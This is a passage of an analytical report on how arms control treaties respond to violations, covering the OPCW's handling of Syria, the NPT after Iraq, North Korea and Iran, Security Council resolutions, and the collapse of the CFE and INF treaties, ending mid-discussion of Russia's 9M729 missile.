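Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* describes what followed. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind these attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons it still had, and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this, so on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation. Asharq Al-Awsat reported a vote of 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria, Russia, China and Iran were among those against.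 The OPCW had never before imposed this penalty on a member.

Article XII of the convention allows a party's privileges to be suspended when it ignores a request to correct a violation. Syria lost its privileges this way but was still bound by all its duties. For a weapons ban, this is a better remedy than suspending the treaty under the Vienna Convention, which would have released Syria, or the parties responding to it, from the ban.

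Abstentions do not count toward the two-thirds, which made these votes easier to win.

| Decision of the Conference | For | Against | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to name attackers, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 71 |
| Budget, November 2019 | 106 | 19 | 84 |
| Suspension of Syria's rights, April 2021 | 87 | 15 | 68 |
| Budget, November 2023 | 98 | 8 | 71 |

Opponents tried to use the budgets against the investigators. In 2019 Russia and China objected to money for the team, and the United States asked for a roll-call vote. The American think tank FDD (2024) reports the 2023 vote count. In 2025 the Conference adopted the budget without a vote, though Russia dissociated itself from the consensus. If budgets had required consensus, Russia could have stopped the team's work in any of these years by refusing to approve the money.

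The findings and the suspension had little visible effect on Assad's government. It had already refused a visa to the team's coordinator in 2019, and it continued to deny the attacks. In November 2023 the Conference also recommended that parties stop exporting certain chemicals and equipment to Syria. The investigators carried on without access to the country. They have since blamed Assad's government for several more attacks and the Islamic State group for one (text reproduced by UN Watch, 2026).

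### After the fall of Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. The new government inherited Syria's obligations and promised to meet them. It let inspectors into sites that Assad had closed to them, and by November 2026 it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in June Syria amended its declaration. These finds confirmed that Assad's declaration was incomplete, as OPCW staff had said for years.

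The new government wanted Syria's vote back, but under the 2021 decision it first had to complete all the measures demanded in 2020. It could not do so quickly, because it did not know where everything was. The United States' *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) acknowledged this problem. In November 2025 the Conference got around the condition by authorising the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". The text of that decision, OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), adds that the decision sets no precedent.

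Brazil (2025) objected that the vague wording hid a change to the criteria that states had negotiated intensely in 2021. According to OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), Brazil proposed amendments to preserve the criteria, then withdrew the amendments and dissociated itself from the consensus.

On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal that 66 states had co-sponsored with Qatar. Ten days earlier, according to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues that OPCW staff had raised about Syria's declaration were still unresolved. The decision was nevertheless reasonable because it rewarded a government for exposing its predecessor's weapons, and Syria still has to settle the remaining issues. Drafters should make the end of a penalty depend on things the state can control, such as access and disclosure, because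 a new government may be unable to give a full account of a secret programme.

In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, the first declared chemical weapons destroyed there since 2014. The OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference in November that a team had just found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Abdulghany puts the additional cost of the work in 2027 at about €12.3 million.

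Syria's recent cooperation followed the fall of Assad, which the OPCW did not bring about, so it is weak evidence that naming attackers or suspending a state's voting rights makes a violator comply. The years of investigation were still useful because they left the OPCW with a list of open questions, a record of attacks and staff who could begin work within months of Assad's fall.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

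The parties have been slower to act against Russia. The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids its use as a method of warfare. In 2024 OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed that samples from the front line in Ukraine contained CS, a type of tear gas. Ukraine then investigated one attack from September of that year with the OPCW's help. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that Ukraine relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which it said showed a drone dropping a gas grenade on Ukrainian soldiers. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents. Russia denies using banned chemicals and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

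The laboratories could identify the gas but not which army had dropped it, so linking it to a state required other evidence, as in Salisbury. The report is also Ukraine's own rather than an independent OPCW finding, which makes it easier for Russia to dismiss. Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, praised the report but said the necessary next step was for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators independently. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union also asked for the perpetrators to be identified through the OPCW, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

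Russia has lost its seat on the Executive Council, though it keeps its vote. TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* reports that Russia missed re-election in 2023 with 65 of the 66 votes it needed. It received 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in 2026. An election requires no finding of guilt, so states can use it to express disapproval long before an investigation is complete.

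After the latest defeat, Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that countries with shared military interests now held more than a third of the seats. The Executive Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members, or 28 of 41. A group with 14 seats can block these decisions but needs 14 more votes to pass one, and it cannot amend the convention at all if Russia votes no. The voting rules therefore do not support Tarabrin's claim, in TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*, that the group can change the convention's provisions "as it wishes". He has a better case that a body dominated by one side's allies will find it harder to persuade the other side that its findings are fair.

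### What the CCW lacks

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention could act against a violator because they had a permanent organisation, could decide by a two-thirds vote, and had laboratories whose results were hard to dispute. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has none of these. Its parties meet every year and have a small support staff in Geneva, but no inspectors, elected council or investigators. They decide by consensus, so an accused party could block an inquiry into its own conduct.

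The CCW also has no quick way to update technical rules. The standard for detectable mines is in a technical annex to the amended mine protocol, but the parties would have to amend that annex like the rest of the protocol. States could write a faster annex procedure into a protocol on autonomous weapons. The Novichok case suggests that such a procedure works best when a general rule already covers the weapon and the annex only adds detail.

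Of the three conditions, voting would probably make the most difference, because the parties used it to create the investigation team, pay for it and act on its findings. But Russia and the United States are unlikely to accept majority decisions on autonomous weapons after opposing even the start of negotiations. Evidence would be a problem under any voting rule, because the software that selected a target may survive only in the attacker's own records, which the attacker can alter or delete. After a chemical attack, by contrast, chemists can identify traces of sarin in soil weeks later.

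## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after Iraq and North Korea

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has had worse violations than most treaties. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a party, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and later tested a bomb. The parties have never amended the text in response. They have relied on an optional inspection agreement and on UN Security Council orders, which can bind states without their consent.

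The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and every party commits to negotiate on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

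### Article VIII and its many vetoes

Article VIII of the treaty, reproduced in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, sets the rules for amendments. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties (64 of 191) can demand a conference to consider it. Approval takes a majority of all the parties (96), including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that held a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors on the day the proposal was circulated. The nuclear-weapon states normally hold five of the board's 35 seats, so up to 30 other states also have a veto, or slightly fewer when non-parties such as India or Pakistan are on the board.

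The same states can block the amendment again at the next stage, because it enters into force only once a majority of the parties, including all of those states, have ratified it. Even then it binds only the parties that ratify it. If 190 parties ratified a stricter inspection rule and one board member refused, the rule would bind nobody. A refusal by a state outside the board would leave the other 190 bound, but a government with a secret programme would be the most likely to refuse. An amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention is also easy to block, but once in force it binds every party.

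The text has stayed the same partly because of the voting rules and partly because nuclear and non-nuclear states both have more to lose from reopening the bargain than they could expect to gain. Many non-nuclear states would use an amendment conference to demand a deadline for disarmament, which the nuclear powers would reject, and the nuclear powers would ask for stricter inspections of everyone else. The parties would also need an amendment to admit India, Israel or Pakistan as nuclear-armed members, because Article IX reserves that status for states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, but few governments want to reward states for staying out.

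The parties made one important change without using Article VIII. Article X provided for a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a limited time. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The decision bound every party without ratification because each had accepted the procedure when it joined.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

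Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers there, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre the inspectors already knew well. They had missed it because their routine inspections covered only the material Iraq had declared, at agreed points in declared facilities.

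The IAEA could respond without amending the treaty. Article III requires safeguards on all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities but leaves the details to an agreement between each state and the agency. The agency first made more use of its existing powers, for instance by taking dust samples in places its inspectors could already enter. It needed each state's consent for wider powers. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a state can conclude with the agency alongside its safeguards agreement. The protocol is meant to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021).

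| | Safeguards agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state reports | Nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, production of centrifuge parts and exports of specialised equipment |
| Where inspectors routinely go | Agreed points in declared facilities | Any place on a nuclear site |
| Notice for a visit | 24 hours or a week, depending on the facility | 24 hours, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting |
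| Places the state has not declared | A special inspection, with the state's agreement or after a decision by the board | Environmental samples at locations the agency chooses |

By the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons (73%) had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, and four had neither.

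States without an additional protocol in force at that time included Egypt, Iran, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force, as the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows. Iran signed in 2003 and has twice applied the protocol without ratifying it, the second time from January 2016 under the nuclear deal it had made with six powers in 2015. According to a timeline by the American broadcaster KVIA, Iran told the IAEA it would stop applying the protocol from 23 February 2021, almost three years after the United States had left the deal. The agency could then no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was making, although it could still inspect the declared enrichment plants.

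The protocol has therefore made cheating harder mainly in states that were willing to be watched. A refusal to sign is some evidence that a state wants to hide something, as Japan's silence was in 1938, but it is weak evidence because a state may also refuse on principle. Brazil has no protocol and, according to Hiroshima for Peace, opposes turning a voluntary measure into the standard for the whole safeguards system. South Africa has a protocol and wants every state to conclude one, but it regards the protocol as voluntary.

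Other governments have tried to make the protocol harder to refuse. *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (2024), a working paper from the Vienna Group of Ten (now eleven states, including Australia, Canada and Sweden), asked the NPT parties to declare that a safeguards agreement with an Additional Protocol is the current standard of verification. It also urged suppliers to require a protocol before agreeing to new nuclear exports. The second idea is more promising because suppliers can apply it without Brazil's or Iran's consent, but it works only if all of them apply it. In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reported that a proposed American deal with Saudi Arabia would permit inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. If the United States supplies Saudi Arabia on those terms, other suppliers will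 have little reason to insist on more.

### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992, years after the treaty's deadline. Inspectors soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty.

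Under Article X, a party may leave if it "decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the Security Council, and explain what the events are. North Korea's withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June 1993, but the day before, after talks with the United States, it "suspended" the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

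For the next nine years, North Korea claimed a special position, neither fully inside the treaty nor outside it. It left the IAEA in 1994, though the agency maintained that the safeguards agreement was still in force. Later that year it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed at the end of 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced it was ending the suspension of its withdrawal and would be free of the treaty the next day.

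North Korea was in effect arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Article X has no provision for pausing a notice. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, and by analogy North Korea had cancelled its first notice and needed to give a new one, which would have expired on 10 April 2003. The second reading is better, because under the first a state could suspend its notice with one day left and then leave at any time with one day's warning, and the other parties would lose the three months that Article X gives them to react.

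The dispute over how to count the notice period mattered for only three months, since North Korea had not reversed its withdrawal by April. Anyone who argues that it is still a party must point to another defect, for example that it did not notify every party properly, that its reasons were inadequate, or that a state in violation may not leave. None of these arguments is conclusive. Article X lets a withdrawing state judge its own supreme interests and does not bar violators from leaving.

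The other parties have never formally decided whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. At a meeting in 2003, the chair took charge of North Korea's nameplate instead. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, other parties do not recognise the withdrawal as legally valid. Their position avoids rewarding North Korea, but it has not brought back the inspectors. It is also hard to reconcile with treating North Korea as absent from conferences that decide by consensus, where a party that attends could block any text about itself.

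### Attempts to make leaving costlier

North Korea had used its membership to gain access to nuclear technology and training, then left when inspectors asked difficult questions. Its safeguards agreement was to last only as long as its membership, so a valid withdrawal would end the inspections too. Since 2003, European governments, the United States and others have proposed several ways to discourage other states from doing the same:

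- The parties, the Security Council or both would meet as soon as a state gave notice, to examine its reasons.
- The state would remain responsible for violations it committed while it was a party.
- Nuclear material and equipment that it had acquired as a party would stay under safeguards permanently.
- Suppliers could demand the return of what they had sold.

The parties could adopt any of these without an amendment, as shared understandings at a review conference, which they hold every five years. But review conferences decide by consensus, and Iran and many other states in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, regard withdrawal as a sovereign right. They argue that a conference may not use interpretation to restrict that right, which can only be changed by an amendment under Article VIII. They are also reluctant to accept new duties while the nuclear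 powers do so little about disarmament.

The legal objection is much stronger against some proposals than others. Responsibility for past violations is already part of the law, because under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention the end of a treaty does not affect obligations that arose from carrying it out. A meeting would not take away a state's right to leave. But permanent safeguards would be a new duty for a state that had left the treaty, and would be hard to impose without its consent. The political objection applies to all the proposals, since a government can refuse to agree even to a text that only restates the law.

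In resolution 1887 of September 2009, the Security Council took up some of these ideas. It promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, affirmed that a state that withdraws remains responsible for earlier violations, and encouraged suppliers to include a right of return in their contracts. This right would have had little effect on North Korea's plutonium programme, because North Korea had built the reactor itself. It is more useful against a state that depends on imported reactors or fuel. The Vienna Group of Ten raised withdrawal again at the 2026 review conference, which ended without substantive agreement.

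### How the Security Council binds states that never consented

The Security Council can bind states without the consent that a treaty requires. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Once the Council has found a threat to international peace, Chapter VII lets it order measures short of force that bind every member. Such a decision needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, can veto it. Resolution 2118, on Syria's chemical weapons, relied on Article 25 and provided for Chapter VII measures in case of non-compliance.

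The Council had already used Chapter VII against North Korea. On 14 October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test, it unanimously adopted resolution 1718. The resolution demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, and required it to give up its nuclear weapons and programmes and comply strictly with the obligations of NPT parties. The argument about the three months' notice then mattered much less, because North Korea had the same obligations whether or not it had left the treaty. The resolution also banned trade with North Korea in major weapons and in nuclear and missile technology, and set up a committee to oversee the sanctions.

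The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, a few months after investigators exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The network had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The NPT restricts governments but barely covers private traffickers. Resolution 1540 requires all states to deny support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to make such activity a crime under national law, and to control exports and guard sensitive materials. These duties also apply to India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT.

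### Legislation by fifteen states

Resolution 1540 resembles a treaty in that it has no end date, names no state and requires governments to pass laws. Before the vote, India and Pakistan objected that the Security Council had no authority to legislate for the world, though Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for the final text. The UN Charter's drafters gave the Council its powers so that it could respond to particular crises. Critics say that by imposing general rules it bypasses negotiation and ratification, and takes over work that belongs to all states. The permanent members can also write rules for other states while vetoing any they don't want to follow themselves.

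Defenders answer that under the Charter a threat to peace need not be tied to a single country or crisis, and that states consented to the Council's powers when they joined the UN. Both points are correct, but the consent is very general. A government that joined in 1955 could foresee sanctions against an aggressor much more easily than an order to rewrite its export laws. Any procedure that binds states to future rules has the same problem, including the annex procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, though that one covers only technical matters.

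States have accepted resolution 1540 more because the Council was cautious than because of the legal arguments for it. The Council heard from dozens of states in an open debate before the vote, let each government decide how to write its laws, and stated that the resolution didn't change anyone's rights or obligations under the NPT or the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Most states have since reported to the committee that monitors its implementation, and the Vienna Group of Ten treats the resolution as binding on all states. So few governments now challenge its validity that the debate is mostly about whether the Council should pass another resolution like it.

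A resolution like 1540 could require states to keep autonomous weapons, or the software that controls them, away from armed groups. Russia and the United States might agree to that because it would not limit their own forces. They would be very unlikely to agree to a resolution that did, and either could veto it.

### What a veto can stop

Vetoes have also weakened the measures against North Korea. In 2009 the Council created a panel of experts to investigate violations of the sanctions. The panel's reports named ships, companies and officials, and its mandate had to be renewed every year. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, and the panel closed at the end of April. By then Russia was using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions it had voted for, and the panel had begun to report on the deliveries.

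Russia could end the panel by vetoing its renewal, but the sanctions have no end date and remain in force, and Britain, France or the United States can veto their repeal. The lesson for drafters is to give monitoring bodies the same duration as the rules they monitor. Eleven states, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. It can publish evidence, but other UN members have no duty to cooperate with it, and Russia can dismiss it as the work of Russia's opponents.

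The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran found a way to keep a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. When the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, it allowed any state still taking part in the deal to report a serious violation. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions came back in September. Russia and China deny that the move was valid, so the sanctions were formally restored without the cooperation needed to enforce them.

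### Iran and the 2026 review conference

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, according to its report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. An agreement in September 2025 to resume inspections lasted ten weeks.

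The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Two months later, the NPT parties met in New York for their review conference, which ran until 22 May. Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that an important obstacle to agreement was a sentence in the final draft that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told them that the American delegation insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft to a decision.

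Iran has already promised under Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons, so most of the sentence repeated an existing duty. But it singled out one party, and the word "never" went further than the treaty, which lets any party withdraw. The delegates had also dropped a paragraph on North Korea, apparently because Russia objected. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The treaty's obligations are unaffected, but any understanding on withdrawal will have to wait at least until the next conference, due in 2031, unless the parties arrange an earlier meeting.

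On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. China, Niger and Russia voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because China and Russia consider the referral to have no legal basis. After the board reported Iran in 2006, both countries allowed the Council to order a halt to Iran's uranium enrichment and then impose sanctions.

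Iran told the September meeting that it could not give inspectors safe access to bombed facilities. That is a plausible reason to delay inspections, but it does not explain why Iran has not reported where its uranium is. It may fear that a report would give its enemies new targets. In November it said that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran is thought to have about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The IAEA cannot confirm that the material is still in peaceful use, but this does not mean it has evidence that Iran has diverted it.

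Iran is still a party to the NPT and officially denies wanting nuclear weapons. In late March, members of its parliament introduced a fast-track bill to withdraw from the treaty, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the state to consider withdrawing. The Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity* quotes its view that Iran could no longer rely on international institutions to protect its rights. Eleven days later, the head of parliament's security committee said the bills were ready but needed a decision by the country's leadership, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Kommersant reports that the Kremlin does not want Iran to leave.

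Iran would have a better case for withdrawal under Article X than North Korea had, because two nuclear-armed states have bombed its nuclear facilities, and it would be hard to argue that this was unrelated to the treaty's subject matter. If Iran gave proper notice on 1 January 2027, its treaty membership and its safeguards agreement would both end on 1 April. Only states that accept the snapback would consider Iran still bound by the restored Security Council resolutions, which forbid it to enrich uranium. More than twenty years after North Korea's exit, the NPT parties have still not agreed on what should happen during the three-month notice period.

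## The INF and CFE treaties: revisions that rivals did not complete

Most parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have preferred not to change its text, but the members of two treaties from the end of the Cold War wanted changes and never completed them. NATO governments signed a revision of the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) but refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. The United States and Russia invited other countries to join their 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty, which banned a class of missiles, but none accepted. The United States left the INF treaty in 2019, and Russia left the CFE treaty in 2023.

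### Limits for two alliances

The CFE treaty gave NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact equal limits on their forces between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, and divided these allowances among its members. The treaty worked well at first. States had carried out about 6,000 inspections by 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*. Estimates of the number of weapons they destroyed range from 50,000 to more than 70,000, as Graef notes in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*.

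By the time the CFE treaty entered into force in November 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union no longer existed. Former Warsaw Pact members began joining NATO in 1999, but they remained in the treaty's eastern group. In January 2007 the 22 NATO members in the treaty had a combined allowance of 101,697 weapons, while the original limits for one alliance add up to 78,800. Russia complained that NATO had exceeded the original limits. NATO's total allowance was above the original total, but its members held 61,281 weapons, which was below it.

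Russia also objected to the treaty's special limits for the northern and southern flanks of Europe, which restricted where it could station heavy weapons on its own territory. The parties redrew the flank zone in 1996 to loosen these limits, but Russia still exceeded them.

### The adapted treaty of 1999

On 19 November 1999, all thirty parties signed the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) at a summit in Istanbul. It replaced the alliance limits with two kinds of ceiling for each country. A national ceiling limits the weapons a state owns in the treaty area, and a territorial ceiling limits the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on its soil, whoever owns them.

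Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot herziening van het Verdrag inzake conventionele strijdkrachten in Europa* (2001) shows how the two ceilings would have worked together. Germany could own up to 3,444 tanks and have up to 4,704 on its territory, which left room for 1,260 allied tanks even if its own army was at full strength. Poland's ceilings were both 1,730, so it could permanently host allied tanks only by keeping fewer of its own, though it could exceed the territorial ceiling for temporary deployments. Russia could own up to 6,350 tanks but keep no more than 1,300 of them in its flank regions.

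The adapted treaty also required a state to have the host country's advance consent, or a UN Security Council resolution, before stationing weapons abroad. It allowed new members to join, which the original treaty did not. This mattered to Russia because Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were outside the treaty and about to enter NATO, and could then have hosted any number of allied tanks near the Russian border.

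Under Article 31, the revision would enter into force only after all thirty signatories had ratified it, so any one of them could block it, just as any of 44 listed states can block the test ban. Iceland, whose national ceiling was zero for every type of weapon, could delay it just as Russia could. *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the depositary's record in the Dutch Treaty Database, lists only three ratifications: Belarus in 2000, Kazakhstan in 2003 and Russia in 2004. Ukraine approved the revision but never deposited its ratification.

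### The troops in Georgia and Moldova

Russia made several promises at Istanbul about its forces in Georgia and Moldova. The OSCE's *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties* (1999) and *Istanbul Summit Declaration* (1999) contain these promises, which were political commitments and not part of the adapted treaty. NATO members decided not to ratify the treaty until Russia had kept these promises.

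| Russia's promise | Deadline | Position in June 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the Vaziani and Gudauta bases in Georgia | 1 July 2001 | Vaziani closed; Russia said it had left Gudauta, but Georgia disagreed |
| Settle with Georgia how long the Batumi and Akhalkalaki bases would stay | End of 2000 | Withdrawal agreement signed in March 2006 |
| Withdraw all its forces from Moldova | End of 2002 | A small force and large stocks of ammunition remained |

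The condition was based on the treaty itself. US Secretary of State Colin Powell argued in a speech, quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Officially Repudiates Troop-Withdrawal Obligations on Moldova and Georgia*, that the host country's consent was one of the treaty's core principles. Moldova's constitution prohibits foreign forces on its territory, so if NATO states had ratified the adapted treaty before Russia withdrew its troops, Russia would have been in breach as soon as it took effect.

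Russia answered that a legally binding treaty could not depend on political promises. The Final Act partly supports both sides. It records Russia's commitments and a promise by all the parties to "move forward expeditiously" with ratification, and it does not make either conditional on the other. Russia and the NATO states each left a commitment unfulfilled and cited the other's failure as the reason.

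The condition was partly successful as leverage. In June 2007 the American official Daniel Fried said that Russia had closed three of its four bases in Georgia and was "almost there" (Fried (2007), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)*). The condition was less successful in Moldova. Russia removed 42 trainloads of arms and ammunition in 2003 but only one in the first part of 2004 (Boese, in *Dispute Over Russian Withdrawals From Georgia, Moldova Stall CFE Treaty*). Russia said that separatists in Transnistria, the breakaway region where the weapons were, had blocked the trains, and that its roughly 1,400 soldiers there were keeping the peace.

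Even if NATO had dropped its condition, the treaty might not have entered into force, because Georgia and Moldova were among the thirty states that had to ratify it. Neither had much reason to ratify while Russian troops remained on its territory without its consent.

### Suspension and withdrawal

In June 2007 Russia called a special conference and presented six demands, including lower limits for NATO and bringing the adapted treaty into force, or at least applying it provisionally. None won full support, and on 14 July Russia gave notice that it would suspend the original treaty in 150 days. *Statement Issued by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2007) called the treaty "hopelessly outdated". It said Russia would stop inspections and exchanges of information and would no longer be bound by any limits, although the size of its forces would depend on other states' restraint.

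The CFE Treaty allowed withdrawal but did not mention suspension. Hollis (2007), in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation*, notes that withdrawal required 150 days' notice. Russia may have reasoned that a state entitled to withdraw could take the milder step of suspending, but Hollis doubts that the two rights are interchangeable under the Vienna Convention. This reasoning is stronger for Russia than for Ukraine's suspension of the landmine ban, because Russia gave the full notice and could lawfully have withdrawn on the day it suspended. Hollis also suggests a domestic reason for choosing suspension, since Russian law let President Putin suspend a treaty by decree but not end one.

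NATO then softened its position. Under a "parallel actions" plan that the United States proposed in autumn 2007 and NATO set out in March 2008, NATO members would move toward ratification while Russia was still carrying out agreed steps. Nesterenko (2008), in *Russian Foreign Minister Spokesperson on NATO and the CFE Treaty*, replied that Russia would have to take concrete steps in return for vague promises to "consider" its concerns. He also objected to using arms control to settle "frozen conflicts" in the former Soviet Union.

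By then the plan had little chance. Russia had fought a war with Georgia in August 2008 and recognised the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states, so it no longer accepted that its troops there needed Georgia's consent. New talks failed in 2011, partly over the same principle of host-country consent. That November the United States stopped giving Russia information and access under the treaty but continued to apply it to the other parties, and its allies did the same. The treaty operated for the next twelve years without Russia, whose army concerned NATO most.

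Russia gave notice on 9 June 2023 that it would withdraw from the CFE treaty, and it left on 7 November. It cited the failure to ratify the adapted treaty, NATO's enlargement and, apparently, the supply of arms to Ukraine. It particularly objected to Finland joining NATO. Finland had never been in the CFE treaty and could have joined only the adapted version.

NATO members responded by suspending the treaty, though not all at the same time. Germany, for example, waited 150 days, while Poland stopped applying it at once. The American ambassador, Carpenter (2023), justified the suspension by citing a fundamental change of circumstances, the same ground Ukraine later used for the landmine ban. This ground fits the CFE treaty better, because a balance between two sides loses its purpose when one side leaves, and the landmine ban never promised its members a balance.

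Graef blames the collapse on a deeper failure to agree on Russia's place in Europe, and the adapted treaty probably would not have survived the invasion of Ukraine. But the German researcher Wolfgang Zellner wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Conventional Arms Control in Europe* that NATO's condition was the main obstacle to progress in the decade before 2012. Without that condition, inspectors might have kept visiting Russian bases after 2007, and the Baltic states might have accepted limits.

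### A missile ban with two problems

The INF treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Russia and other successor states then took over the Soviet Union's obligations.

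China was never a party to the INF Treaty and built up a large force of the missiles it banned. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Harry Harris, told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China joined. By then the United States had also accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, so it faced a violator in Europe as well as a non-party in Asia.

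### The evidence on the 9M729

The United States raised concerns about the missile with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014, but did not release the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, until late 2017. According to the U.S. State Department (2018), Russia did not admit that the missile existed until then, and afterwards claimed that it could not fly more than 500 kilometres.

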